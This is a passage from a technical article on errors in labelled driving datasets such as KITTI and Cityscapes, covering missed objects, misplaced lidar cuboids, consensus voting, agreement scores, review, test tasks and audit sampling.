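If labels have a random error of 30 cm and a shared offset of 10 cm, averaging 100 of them leaves an error of 10.4 cm, and averaging 10,000 still leaves 10 cm. The errors in Wang and colleagues' study were mostly centred on zero, which favours collecting more labels. The detector still lost accuracy, but detectors do more than average their labels.

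For segmentation, a team can also choose a quicker kind of label. *What's the Point* (2015) gave each kind of label the same budget of 60 hours, and marking objects with single points produced better models than the alternatives it tested. A label that only names what is in an image costs about a hundredth as much as a full segmentation, according to *Full or Weak annotations?* (2023). Splitting the budget between these two kinds can produce a better model than spending it all on segmentation, but a poor split can make the model much worse, and the best split varies by dataset. The accuracy of outlines can matter too. In *How to Efficiently Annotate Images for Best-Performing Deep Learning Based Segmentation Models* (2023), models trained on everyday photographs improved as the outlines became more accurate.

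*MixSIS* (2026) chooses an outline, a box, a point or just a class as the label for each object, depending on properties such as shape. Objects with irregular shapes and fine parts need more careful labelling because a model trained on less detailed labels easily misses some of those parts. In a street scene, a bicycle would probably need a full outline, while a box would probably be enough for a delivery van.

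More careful labelling doesn't always improve a model's score. *The Effect of Improving Annotation Quality on Object Detection Datasets* (2022) reports that relabelling raised the scores of five models on Open Images but lowered them on COCO.

In driving data, neighbouring frames in a recording are almost identical, so another thousand frames from the same drive probably improve a model much less than another thousand unrelated photographs. Saving time on each box therefore helps mainly if the team uses that time to label new places and situations. Test labels need more care, but test sets such as the one in nuScenes are much smaller than the training sets, so the extra care adds comparatively little work.

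## What errors do labelled driving datasets contain?

Some errors are random, such as when a labeller overlooks one parked car among thirty that someone else would probably have marked. Systematic errors repeat in the same direction, such as when every box around a fast car sits too far forward. Two careful labellers can also disagree without either making a mistake if the guideline leaves a question open, for example by not specifying whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian.

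These errors also need different remedies. A second labeller can find the parked car, but will probably repeat a systematic error if they work from the same data in the same way. The construction worker will remain a problem until somebody decides on a rule and applies it to the existing labels.

### Eighteen types of error

Saeeda and colleagues studied what goes wrong in practice through 19 interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe, including the UK. The companies ranged from a carmaker to a labelling supplier. The team began with 64 problems, merged those that overlapped, and dropped any that came up three times or fewer. They sorted the remaining 18 into three groups.

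| Group | What goes wrong | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Something necessary is absent | Missing attributes; no feedback loop; privacy and compliance gaps; rare cases left out; too many recordings of common conditions; sensors out of step |
| Accuracy | The label does not match the scene | Wrong class; badly fitting box; wrong level of detail; insufficient guidance; bias, including too much trust in pre-labels |
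| Consistency | Similar objects get different labels | Disagreement between labellers; ambiguous instructions; labellers unaware of the purpose; details lost between companies; too little review and record-keeping; no common standards; labels that do not line up across sensors |

At least seven of the 18 types are causes rather than errors. A missing feedback loop, for example, lets labellers repeat the same wrong label for months. The team included such causes to cover the whole process. Some types also overlap, since "insufficient guidance" and "ambiguous instructions" both describe a guideline that people can't follow reliably. The list has no separate type for objects that a labeller overlooked.

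The list is therefore more useful for finding the source of a problem than for counting wrong labels. Four practitioners who reviewed it saw it much the same way. One, a safety expert at a carmaker, called it a "failure-mode catalogue", after the lists engineers keep of the ways a part can fail.

Within the three groups, the experts most often raised missing feedback, one-sided recordings, insufficient guidance and ambiguous instructions. This shows which problems experts worry about, but nobody checked how many labels each problem makes wrong.

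### How instructions go wrong

An expert at the labelling supplier said that labellers should not have to read 140 pages to understand a guideline, and that the supplier often revises the guidelines customers send. But shorter guidelines leave more cases undecided. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), a second paper based on these interviews, quotes a data scientist who considers it contradictory to ask for concise guidelines that also cover every detail. The construction worker is one of the paper's examples. Labellers can interpret even a short rule such as "mark only the visible parts" differently.

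A quality specialist with 18 years' experience argued that nobody can write unambiguous rules because the images are ambiguous. If so, better guidelines can reduce disagreement but not eliminate it.

Labellers often don't know what their labels are for, and some told an engineer that they could do better work if they did. For example, a testing expert at the carmaker said that if a box is too small, a collision-avoidance system will underestimate the size of the obstacle. A labeller who knew this could choose the larger box when unsure.

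Information also gets lost between companies. A carmaker may write the requirements but not share them directly with the labelling supplier, so the labellers receive incomplete or altered instructions. Labelling in-house does not entirely prevent this. An engineer at a carmaker said that in-house teams tend to explain the details in meetings and then forget them. Another interviewee had worked with a list of classes from the United States that did not include trams.

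Rules also change during a project. When a customer adds an attribute, the supplier has to send finished batches back for correction. Supervisors can add to the inconsistency by changing labels because they interpret the guideline differently. One data scientist reported that in one case, fixing errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as labelling properly from the start.

The interview sample is European, and the researchers chose people for their expertise. The interviewees' job titles include researchers, engineers and quality experts, but no ordinary labellers, so the evidence about what labellers misunderstand is second-hand. Tommy Johansson, who co-wrote the error list, works for the labelling company Kognic, which benefits when carmakers worry about label quality. These limits don't make the reported causes implausible, but interviews can't show how common the resulting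 errors are.

### What relabelling found

Counting errors requires a second, more careful set of labels. Penquitt and colleagues produced such labels for the driving datasets KITTI and Cityscapes and for the photograph collections Pascal VOC and COCO. They tried to label every visible object, and at least 11 people judged each object's class. In the Cityscapes training images, they kept the original boxes and only added labels for missing objects.

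Three experts then estimated how many objects each set of labels had missed. They counted every object they could see in 600 random images from each dataset, or in all 500 validation images for Cityscapes.

| Dataset | Original labels | After relabelling | Change | Original miss rate | New miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | +5% | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | +9% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
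| COCO (validation images) | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | +60% | 41.5% | 11.6% |

Even this effort missed more than one object in ten in KITTI, including some that the original dataset had labelled. Experts reviewed the 849 original KITTI boxes that had no counterpart among the new labels and accepted 594 as objects that belonged in the dataset. Adding original boxes back after this review and a further check of their classes lowered the miss rate to 10.6% in KITTI and 2.8% in Cityscapes. The experts may also have overlooked objects, which would make all of these miss rates somewhat too low.

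Wrong classes were rare. The comparison found 1,026 in KITTI, or 2.6% of the original number of labels, and 85 in Cityscapes, or 0.1%. These counts are probably too low, because Penquitt and colleagues compared classes only where the old and new boxes overlapped with an IoU above 0.7. But experts also found few in a separate review of 200 original labels from each dataset, judging the class definitely wrong for five in KITTI and three in Cityscapes.

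Some types of object were much more likely to be missing than others. The number of sitting people labelled in KITTI rose from 222 to 1,030. In the Cityscapes validation images, the number of labelled bicycles rose by 59%, from 1,175 to 1,872. Not all of the additional bicycles had been overlooked, because the Cityscapes rules allow one label for a whole group of bicycles, and the comparison excluded group labels.

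Labellers can also miss an object for an entire sequence. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) reports finding errors in 32 of 46 validation scenes from a driving dataset published by the ride-hailing company Lyft. One scene was missing labels for 24 tracks (objects followed from frame to frame).

Some datasets contain boxes that should not be there. *AutoVDC* (2025) reports that an automatic checking tool found 39 wrong labels in KITTI, including boxes around objects almost completely hidden from the camera, though these boxes may be correct for the lidar data.

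### When is a missing label a mistake?

KITTI's miss rate of 41.5% includes many objects that nobody was supposed to label. The dataset's creators marked parts of the images as "don't care" regions and left the objects inside them unlabelled. KITTI's scoring rules, *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, do not count a detection as false if it falls in one of these regions or is below the minimum box height of 25 or 40 pixels, depending on the difficulty level.

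The number of missing labels therefore depends heavily on which objects count. The table adds up Penquitt and colleagues' figures for KITTI's training and validation images. "Agreement" is the share of people judging an object who chose the same class, after statistical corrections.

| Objects that count | Missing labels | Share of original labels |
|---|---|---|
| All, at least 50% agreement | 22,710 | 57.4% |
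| The same, outside "don't care" regions | 6,650 | 16.8% |
| The same, and at least 25 pixels high | 1,865 | 4.7% |
| Whole image, at least 40 pixels high and 80% agreement | 961 | 2.4% |
| The same, outside "don't care" regions | 397 | 1.0% |

The first row can exceed the 41.5% miss rate because it is a share of the original labels, not of the visible objects. About 71% of the missing labels are in "don't care" regions, and most of the rest belong to small objects. The lower rows are more useful for judging whether KITTI's labellers did their job. The first row is more relevant to anyone who plans to train a model on the whole image and expects every visible car to be labelled.

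An earlier project found a similar range for pedestrians alone. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) reports between 42 and 683 missing pedestrian labels in 1,497 KITTI images with 896 labelled pedestrians. The count depended on the minimum size, the required certainty and whether it included the "don't care" regions.

Counting only large, unambiguous objects also changes which error is most common. Among all objects in KITTI, missing labels clearly outnumber badly fitting boxes, but among the large, unambiguous ones there are 2,174 badly fitting boxes and only 961 missing labels. The order also reverses in COCO and Pascal VOC. In these three datasets, missing labels are the more common error overall mainly because there are so many small or doubtful objects. In the Cityscapes validation images, the two errors are about equally common among all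 objects (1,255 badly fitting boxes and 1,242 missing labels), while badly fitting boxes are somewhat more common among the large, unambiguous ones (571 and 483).

However, some of the errors counted as badly fitting boxes may really be missing labels. Penquitt and colleagues counted an object as badly boxed if its new box had no match but overlapped an original box with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5. An unlabelled pedestrian standing partly behind a labelled one could meet this definition.

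Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues found a similar mix of errors in a smaller manual correction of KITTI. In 97 images, they adjusted 494 boxes, added 430 and removed 41. All but five of the added boxes were for cars, most of which were heavily hidden, far away or cut off by the edge of the image.

Differences in labelling rules also complicate comparisons between datasets. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (2025) illustrates how labels differ between Cityscapes, Waymo's dataset and nuImages, the image collection that accompanies nuScenes. Datasets can differ in their class definitions, level of detail or style of drawing boxes.

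### Why boxes around fast cars are in the wrong place

Relabelling the same images can't reveal every systematic error in the lidar labels. A rotating lidar typically takes about 0.1 seconds per turn, and its beam reaches each object at a different moment, but the dataset gives every cuboid from that turn the same timestamp. A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) moves 3 m during one turn.

A cuboid fitted to the lidar points shows where the car was when the beam hit it, which may not be where it was at the timestamp. The error is

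speed × time difference

Justo Miro and colleagues give an example from Argoverse 2, a public driving dataset, in which the cuboid matches points recorded 30 milliseconds after the timestamp. That would put the cuboid 0.9 m too far forward for a car moving at 30 m/s, or about 0.4 m at 14 m/s, a typical city speed.

The problem is easiest to see when a vehicle has several lidars, because they scan the same car at different moments and so record it in different places. Justo Miro and colleagues suspect that labellers fitted the cuboid to only one set of points. Datasets with a single lidar can contain the same error, but it is less obvious.

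To estimate the size of the errors, the team worked out a physically plausible path for each vehicle, based on its speed, acceleration and rate of turn. They used the path to move each lidar point to where it would have been at the timestamp, then searched for the cuboid positions that best fitted both the moved points and the path. Their estimate of the error is the distance between the original and corrected cuboids.

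Some original cuboids were up to 2.5 m out of place. The table gives the spread of the errors, which the team defines as three standard deviations. MAN TruckScenes is a public dataset for automated trucks, and the third dataset is the team's own.

| Dataset | Average speed | Spread along the direction of travel | Spread sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 11.1 m/s | 1.36 m | 0.55 m |
| MAN TruckScenes | 13.6 m/s | 2.54 m | 1.19 m |
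| Team's own | 15.6 m/s | 2.17 m | 0.69 m |

These errors follow a pattern that timing problems would produce but random slips would not. They lie mostly along the direction of travel and grow with a vehicle's speed but not its distance. The direction of the error also matches the scan timing. In Argoverse 2, the lidar records its points up to 100 milliseconds after the timestamp, and the cuboids tend to be too far forward. In the other two datasets, the timestamp falls in the middle of the lidar's rotation and the lidars scan most of the traffic before that moment, so the cuboids tend to lag behind.

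Timing probably doesn't explain all of the spread, though. One standard deviation in TruckScenes is about 0.85 m, which a vehicle at the average speed covers in 62 milliseconds, but no point in that dataset is more than 50 milliseconds from the timestamp. Loosely placed cuboids may account for some of the difference. The correction may also contribute, because TruckScenes has labels only twice a second, which makes the path between labels harder to estimate.

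The corrected cuboids contained 18% to 30% more of the moved lidar points than the originals. This does not independently show that the corrected cuboids are more accurate, because the method looks for cuboids that contain as many of those points as possible. An independent test would need another measurement of where the vehicles were, such as one from a precise satellite positioning unit in each vehicle.

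The study covers only ten sequences from each dataset, because correcting a complete dataset would have taken too much computing time. For Argoverse 2, the team chose the ten sequences with the fastest traffic, and all the results leave out objects slower than 3 m/s. The average error across all of Argoverse 2 is therefore probably smaller, and parked cars do not have this error. The team could not check most other well-known datasets because they do not give the exact time of each lidar point. Five of the eight researchers work for the truck maker Traton.

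A second labeller might not notice these errors, because the cuboid fits the visible points well. Justo Miro and colleagues corrected them by moving the cuboids. They think it could be more accurate to leave the cuboids in place and record when the lidar hit each object, but this would depart from the usual practice of giving every cuboid in a frame the same timestamp.

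## How does consensus labelling work, and when does it fail?

Consensus labelling means having several people label the same item and combining their answers. The simplest way to combine them is a majority vote. Suppose three people each decide whether a distant shape is a pedestrian. Each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

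0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

With five people, the majority is right if at least three of them are:

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.590 + 0.328 + 0.073 = 0.991

The first two extra votes cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, and the next two cut it to 0.9%. Voting only helps if people are right more than half the time. If three people are each right 40% of the time, the majority vote is right only 35% of the time.

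### Giving better labellers more weight

A majority vote gives careless and careful labellers equal weight. Weighting labellers by their accuracy would be better, but measuring accuracy requires the right answers, which the vote is supposed to produce. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records, where the true answers were also unknown.

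Their method can start from the majority's answers. It compares each labeller's answers with these to estimate error rates, uses the error rates to estimate how likely each possible answer is to be correct, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

For example, labellers A, B and C decide whether each of 100 objects is a car or a van. All three agree on 47 objects. A disagrees with the other two on 11, B on 21 and C on 21. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that half the objects are vans and that each labeller is equally accurate on both classes.

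If the majority is always right, A's accuracy is 89%, and B and C are at 79%. On the 11 objects where A stands alone, the probability that A is right is then

(0.89 × 0.21²) / (0.89 × 0.21² + 0.11 × 0.79²) = 0.36

The method counts A as 36% right on these objects, does the same for all the others, and recalculates everyone's accuracy.

| Round | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B and C | Chance that A is right when alone |
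|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0% | 79.0% | 36% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 74.6% | 46% |
| 3 | 88.3% | 73.2% | 50% |
| Settled | 95.0% | 70.0% | 78% |

The method ends up giving A's answer more weight than B's and C's combined. If its estimates are correct, 95% of the final answers are right, compared with 89% for a majority vote. Reaching those estimates takes many rounds, and Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure". *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) presents a quicker variant.

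The full method estimates a confusion matrix for each labeller. This table gives the probability of each answer for each true class. If someone often labels vans as "car" but never labels cars as "van", a "van" label from them is strong evidence that the object is a van, while a "car" label is only weak evidence that it is a car.

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a case in which most of the crowd are spammers. Majority voting fails in this case even with unlimited data, while Dawid and Skene's method still converges on the right answers.

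The advantage is less clear in practice. For *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models*, Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues (2025) had more than 550 student volunteers label vehicles in images from traffic cameras in Bengaluru. The researchers combined the labels in two ways, by majority vote and by STAPLE, a method from medical imaging similar to Dawid and Skene's. Detectors trained on the majority-vote labels performed better, but the majority-vote version also contained 12% more boxes, so the voting rule may not be the reason.

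### Combining boxes and cuboids

Votes on a class are easy to count because everyone chooses from the same list, but with boxes, software first has to work out which ones belong to the same object. *BMD-45* (Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger dataset from the same hackathon, in which three to nine people labelled each image. They started from a model's pre-labels, which were simple to match because each had an ID. The software treated two newly added boxes as the same vehicle when their IoU reached 0.6. It then averaged the coordinates and took the most common class.

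A fixed threshold allows less placement error for small objects. An IoU of 0.6 allows a shift of a quarter of the object's length, by the formula for shifted boxes. That is 1.1 m for a 4.5 m car but only 15 cm for a pedestrian whose cuboid is 0.6 m long. If three labellers place their cuboids for the same pedestrian 20 cm apart, the software may count three objects with one vote each, and a majority rule would delete all of them. A lower threshold avoids this but can merge two people who stand close together.

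Averaging labels reduces random errors, but it works badly if labellers follow different rules. When Penquitt and colleagues relabelled the pedestrians in KITTI, some labellers drew boxes around the whole body, including the hidden part, and others only around the visible part, so an average of the two fits neither. The median helps if only one person is far off. If three people place the edge of a box at pixels 100, 102 and 130, the average is about 111 and the median is 102.

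Cuboids also have a heading. Two labellers who enter 1° and 359° almost agree, but the ordinary average is 180°, which points the car backwards. Software has to treat each heading as an arrow and average the arrows. If one labeller has confused the front of a car with the back, the arrows cancel out, so somebody has to settle which end is the front before averaging.

Some methods use alternatives to averaging. *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference* (2024) describes a workflow in which one person draws a box, another checks it, and a third decides whether any objects are left. But checkers tend to be lenient and accept even boxes with an IoU below 0.5. *Bayesian Detector Combination for Object Detection with Crowdsourced Annotations* (2024) uses a detector's predictions to match boxes from different people and to correct each person's typical box errors.

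### Objects that only one person marks

If one labeller out of five marks a pedestrian, that person may have made a mistake or may be the only one who looked carefully. Suppose each labeller has a 40% chance of noticing a particular distant pedestrian and a 2% chance of mistaking a particular post for a pedestrian. The table shows how often each object ends up in the dataset.

| Labellers who must mark it | Pedestrian kept | Post kept |
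|---|---|---|
| At least one (the union) | 92% | 9.6% |
| At least two | 66% | 0.4% |
| At least three (majority) | 32% | 0.01% |

The majority vote misses this pedestrian more often than a single labeller would. The union of all the labels usually includes the pedestrian, but a street can contain far more posts than distant pedestrians, so it also accumulates posts mislabelled as pedestrians.

In their KITTI pedestrian study, Penquitt and colleagues compared two ways of finding people. Three labellers working in turn, each drawing boxes around anyone not yet marked, produced 2,833 boxes. When three labellers first marked people with points and then drew boxes around the points, software merged their boxes into 2,099. The first number may include duplicates, because labellers often overlooked existing boxes. Combining both sets and removing duplicates by hand gave 3,078 boxes, but was so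 slow that the team advised others to use only the point method, with more people placing points and another round to catch missing boxes.

### From points to at least 11 answers

In their later work on four datasets, Penquitt and colleagues separated finding objects from judging them.

1. For each image and class, one person marks every object that might belong to the class with a point, including doubtful ones. Two more people see these points and add any that are missing.
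2. One person draws a box around each marked object. Another checks it, corrects it if necessary, and draws any box that is missing.
3. At least 11 people choose a class for each box or answer "can't solve". If eight say "pedestrian" and three say "cyclist", the dataset records 73% and 27%. This is a soft label.

Experts also looked for missing objects and badly fitting boxes after the second step, and removed duplicates at the end. To find duplicates, they went through overlapping pairs of boxes, starting with the highest IoU, until few of the remaining pairs were around the same object.

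An object that only one person noticed stays in the process until at least 11 people have looked at it. Some objects got 11 more answers, with the classes in random order, and ambiguous ones then got another 11. About half of the KITTI boxes and 8% of the Cityscapes boxes ended up with more than 11 answers. Fewer than 0.1% of the boxes in either dataset still had a tie for the most common answer.

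The procedure cut the share of missed objects by more than half in both driving datasets, but it did not measurably reduce class errors. Experts found wrong classes in 3.5% of the new KITTI labels, compared with 3.4% of the originals. For Cityscapes, they found wrong classes in 3.9% of the new labels and 2.4% of the originals, a difference well within the sampling error. The new labels include many more small objects, which are harder to classify, so the comparison may hide some improvement.

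Eleven answers also give only a rough estimate of how people in general would answer. If 10 of 11 people answer "pedestrian", the 95% confidence interval runs from 62% to 98%.

The wording of the question also matters. In the KITTI pedestrian study, the cheapest method asked 11 people "Is the object a pedestrian?" It introduced several hundred errors, and the team concluded that such low-quality labelling adds more errors than it removes. A second method worked better. It asked 11 people whether the object was a real human and another 11 what the person was doing, then multiplied the share who answered "yes" by the share who answered "walking, running or standing". But the reference labels included these same answers, so the comparison favours the second method.

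### When labellers make the same mistake

All the voting calculations so far assume that labellers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that everyone gives the same wrong answer for 5% of the objects, and that their other mistakes are independent. Each person is still right 90% of the time.

| People voting | All mistakes independent | Half of the mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
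| 3 | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 95.0% |

More votes can never raise the second column above 95%.

Weighted voting can do even worse. Dawid and Skene's model assumes that people's answers are independent given the true label, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains. In the example with cars and vans, B and C agreed on 58% of the objects. Suppose they have learned the same wrong rule and now agree on 90%, while their accuracy stays at 70% and A's at 95%. The method would then estimate A's accuracy at 70% and B's and C's at 95%, giving more weight to the two people who share a mistake than to the one who is usually right.

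Labellers who follow the same guideline can easily make the same mistake, for example if the guideline wrongly tells them to label construction workers as a separate class. Using the same drawing tool can shift everyone's boxes in the same direction. Flaws in lidar data can also cause shared errors. Ten people who fit a cuboid to the displaced points of a fast car will all put it in roughly the same wrong place, and none of them will mark a van that returned no points.

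Pre-labels are another common source, and the Bengaluru hackathon shows how strong their influence can be. In its first week, volunteers left about 83% of the boxes unchanged, and only 1.3% of all their boxes were new. A box's average position was therefore usually very close to the model's original one, however many people had looked at it.

Comparing the *BMD-45* labels with experts' labels gave 78.4% true positives, 5.9% false positives and 15.7% false negatives. These figures add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of all boxes in either set. If so, the consensus missed about 17% of the vehicles the experts labelled (15.7 / 94.1). The model had probably missed many of these vehicles too, and few volunteers added boxes.

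Adding labellers who work under the same conditions would do little to reduce such errors. Hiding the pre-labels from some labellers, or giving them a different tool or another sensor's view of the scene, would help more.

### What agreement scores measure

Companies often measure how much labellers agree, because this doesn't require known answers. The raw percentage of agreement can mislead if one class is very common. Suppose two people each label 95% of vehicles "car" and 5% "van". Even if they answered at random in these proportions, they would agree 90.5% of the time.

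Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. *Label Convergence* (2024) gives the formula as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o stands for how much the labellers actually disagreed and D_e for how much they would disagree by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative score means that people disagree more than chance would predict. If the two labellers agree on 95% of the vehicles, alpha is only 1 − 0.05 / 0.095, or 0.47. *Assessing Data Quality of Annotations with Krippendorff Alpha* (2019) gives 0.67 as the usual benchmark for good agreement and 0.8 for very good.

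Applying Krippendorff's alpha to boxes requires a measure of how far apart two answers are. *Assessing Data Quality of Annotations with Krippendorff Alpha* compares which pixels lie inside a box. Large objects then dominate the score. A truck that fills 400 × 300 pixels has 120 times the area of a pedestrian who fills 20 × 50, so missing the pedestrian barely changes the score. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan, Alonso and Lease, 2022) tests alpha on seven kinds of task, including image boxes. It identifies choosing the distance measure and interpreting the result as the main obstacles to using alpha for such tasks. A score of 0.8 may therefore mean different things in different projects.

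High agreement does not prove that the labels are right or complete. The Bengaluru volunteers' agreement on vehicle classes was 0.86 by Fleiss' kappa, which also corrects for chance, yet their combined labels missed about one vehicle in six. The score only compares the classes people gave to boxes, so it leaves out vehicles that nobody marked.

Agreement can also be a poor way to judge individuals. *Assessing Data Quality of Annotations with Krippendorff Alpha* rates each labeller by how much alpha falls when their labels are left out. Someone who finds distant pedestrians that everyone else misses lowers the group's agreement and gets a bad rating.

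### Which disagreements are worth keeping?

If six people label an object "car" and five label it "van", some may have clicked the wrong button, the object may be too blurred to identify, or the guideline may not define the difference between a car and a van. The soft label is the same in each case, about 55% to 45%.

Careless mistakes are noise and mostly disappear when careful people label the object again. If the image is unclear, they will still disagree, and the soft label preserves useful information that a majority vote would discard. In Penquitt and colleagues' examples of ties, the objects were often small or partly hidden, or the classes looked alike, such as "car" and "van" or "person" and "rider".

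A gap in the guideline, such as the one about construction workers, produces a different pattern of disagreement. The same annotators always choose "pedestrian" and the others never do, so a soft label would record uncertainty about a person who is clearly visible.

On average, the soft labels matched the experts' opinions fairly well. In KITTI, the proposed class received 74% of the votes when experts considered it clearly right, 42% when they were unsure and 25% when they considered it wrong. But the vote shares varied a lot from object to object, so a single soft label is less reliable than these averages suggest. The soft labels also do not measure uncertainty in the position of a box. Measuring that would have required several independent boxes for each object, which the project could not afford.

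### What redundancy costs

Penquitt and colleagues report how long each step took, so the cost of their procedure can be estimated. For the roughly 66,000 boxes in KITTI, placing points took about 150 hours, drawing and checking boxes 270, and choosing classes 620. The total is 1,040 hours, or around €4,700 at €4.50 an hour, not including the experts' time. With only one person doing each step at the same speeds, the work would have taken about 220 hours. The redundancy made it almost five times as expensive, and most of the extra time went into repeated class answers, which did not measurably reduce errors.

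A project can collect fewer answers by asking for more only when people disagree. With a yes-or-no question, a third vote can't change the result if the first two people agree. If each person is right 90% of the time, the first two disagree on 18% of the objects, so a majority of three needs 2.18 answers on average instead of 3, with the same 97.2% accuracy.

Full consensus takes much more work for lidar sequences. The 200-frame sequence in the earlier example took an estimated 3.7 hours with key frames. Three independent versions would take about 11 hours, and then someone would have to match the cuboids in every frame and the object IDs across the whole sequence.

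Amazon's labelling service can't combine several people's labels for point clouds, according to its *Classify objects in a 3D point cloud with object detection*, and Amazon's *Create a 3D-2D point cloud object tracking labeling job* tells customers to assign one worker to each item. A customer could still order the same sequence three times and merge the results itself. Specialist suppliers use their own tools and seem to publish little about how many people label each lidar recording, so it is unclear how common full consensus is in the industry.

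## How do reviews, test tasks and audits find bad labels?

Checking a label takes less time than making one. When Penquitt and colleagues relabelled KITTI, people took about 2 seconds to choose a class for an existing box, compared with about 7 to draw or correct a box. So even a project that can't afford several labellers per object can afford some checks. A second person can review each label, hidden test tasks can measure each labeller's accuracy, software can look for impossible values, and an auditor can inspect a random sample.

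### Reviewing every label

In a full review, a second person checks each finished item and accepts, corrects or returns it. *Argoverse* (2019), which describes an early driving dataset with 11,052 tracked objects, reports that every track was manually reviewed. Some projects add another stage. For *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual traffic situations, one expert reviews a model's proposed labels for driving decisions and a second expert independently audits them. The team removes cases that are still ambiguous, so such cases are rarer in the finished dataset than in real traffic.

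If 5% of labels are wrong and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, 1.5% of labels are still wrong after the review. A second, equally good reviewer would reduce this to 0.45% if the two reviewers' oversights were unrelated. But if a fifth of the original errors, or 1% of all labels, are invisible to both reviewers, the second reviewer only reduces the rate to about 1.1%.

In an example from *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022), commercial labellers and the customer's own auditors both missed a motorcycle that was close to the recording car but visible for less than a second between other vehicles.

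The share of labels that reviewers leave unchanged is a poor measure of the finished data's quality. It describes the labels before correction, as *nuReasoning* points out about its own agreement figures, and it goes up if reviewers get careless.

### Hidden test tasks

A test task has a known answer and looks like ordinary work. If a labeller gets 4 of 100 test tasks wrong, the best estimate of their error rate is 4%. According to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), test tasks should have certain answers and the same format and distribution as the rest of the work. In driving data, these requirements conflict. The right answer is usually certain for a nearby car but often not for a distant shape, so test tasks with certain answers are easier than normal work and make labellers look more accurate than they are.

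*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) gives a rule of thumb that the number of test tasks should be the square root of the number of labels a person provides, which means 100 test tasks for 10,000 labels. A hundred tasks are enough to identify someone who clicks at random, but too few to enforce a strict accuracy target. A labeller who is right 98% of the time will get three or more wrong in about a third of 100-task tests, so an employer who demands 98% and relies on one such test would often penalise people who meet the standard.

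Test tasks also become less useful with reuse. If a company has only a small pool, labellers can work together to identify the tasks and take more care with them, according to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021). The results then measure how well people work when they know someone is checking. Experts can instead check some of the finished answers, which requires no prepared tasks.

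Most research on test tasks concerns multiple-choice questions, but a box has no single correct answer, so the company has to decide how far a labeller's box may differ from the reference. A careful reference for one 200-frame lidar sequence takes hours to make. References for short clips take less time, but short clips don't test whether a labeller keeps the same ID on a car for 20 seconds.

A company can test its reviewers similarly by deleting or shifting some correct boxes and counting how many the reviewers repair. Deleting only the boxes around large, obvious cars would overstate how many real omissions the reviewers find.

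### What automatic rules catch

Software can check every label against simple rules at almost no cost. The values in this table are examples.

| Rule | Label that breaks it | Wrong label that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible size for the class | A car 9 m long | A van of normal size labelled "car" |
| Constant size | A car that grows from 4.2 to 4.9 m | A car with the same wrong length in every frame |
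| Plausible speed | A car that moves 6 m in 0.1 s (216 km/h) | A car that is 0.9 m too far forward in every frame |
| No gaps in a track | A car that vanishes for two frames | A car that nobody labelled at all |
| Agreement with the camera | A cuboid that lands beside the car in the image | A cuboid at slightly the wrong distance |

To check the camera rule, software uses the camera's position and lens properties to calculate where the cuboid's eight corners should appear in the image. It then compares their outline with the image box. A sideways error shows up clearly, but an error in distance is harder to detect. If a labeller puts a car at 51 metres instead of 50, its outline shrinks by only 2%.

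Correct labels can break rules too. A limousine may be longer than the limit for cars, and a cuboid may not line up with its image box because the camera and lidar recorded a fast car at different moments. Someone has to look at each warning, so limits that are too tight waste reviewers' time.

Justo Miro and colleagues found misplaced cuboids of a kind that a simple speed rule can miss. If every cuboid is ahead of the car by the same distance, the movement from frame to frame looks normal. Their method can find such errors because it uses the time of each lidar point. They suggest adding it to the labelling process to refine positions proposed by a person or tracker.

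### How many labels does an audit need?

In an audit, somebody checks a random sample of labels to estimate how many in the whole batch are wrong. Small samples give imprecise estimates. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, calculate that if 5% of a batch of 1,000 labels is wrong, a sample of 100 gives an estimate with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way.

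Suppose a customer wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. If exactly 1% were wrong, the probability that n randomly drawn labels are all correct would be

0.99ⁿ

If 1% of labels are wrong, a random sample of 299 has a less than 5% chance of containing no errors. So if an auditor checks 299 labels and all are correct, an error rate of 1% or more is unlikely. An audit that allows one error needs 473 labels for the same confidence.

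Requiring all 299 sampled labels to be correct would reject many batches from good suppliers. A batch with an error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. Even a batch with an error rate of 0.1% would fail about one time in four.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which they usually aren't within a scene. The same person may have labelled every object in the same rain, with the same misunderstanding of the guideline. Thirty labels from one scene therefore provide less information than 30 from different scenes. A standard correction from survey statistics multiplies the sample size by

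1 + (m − 1)r

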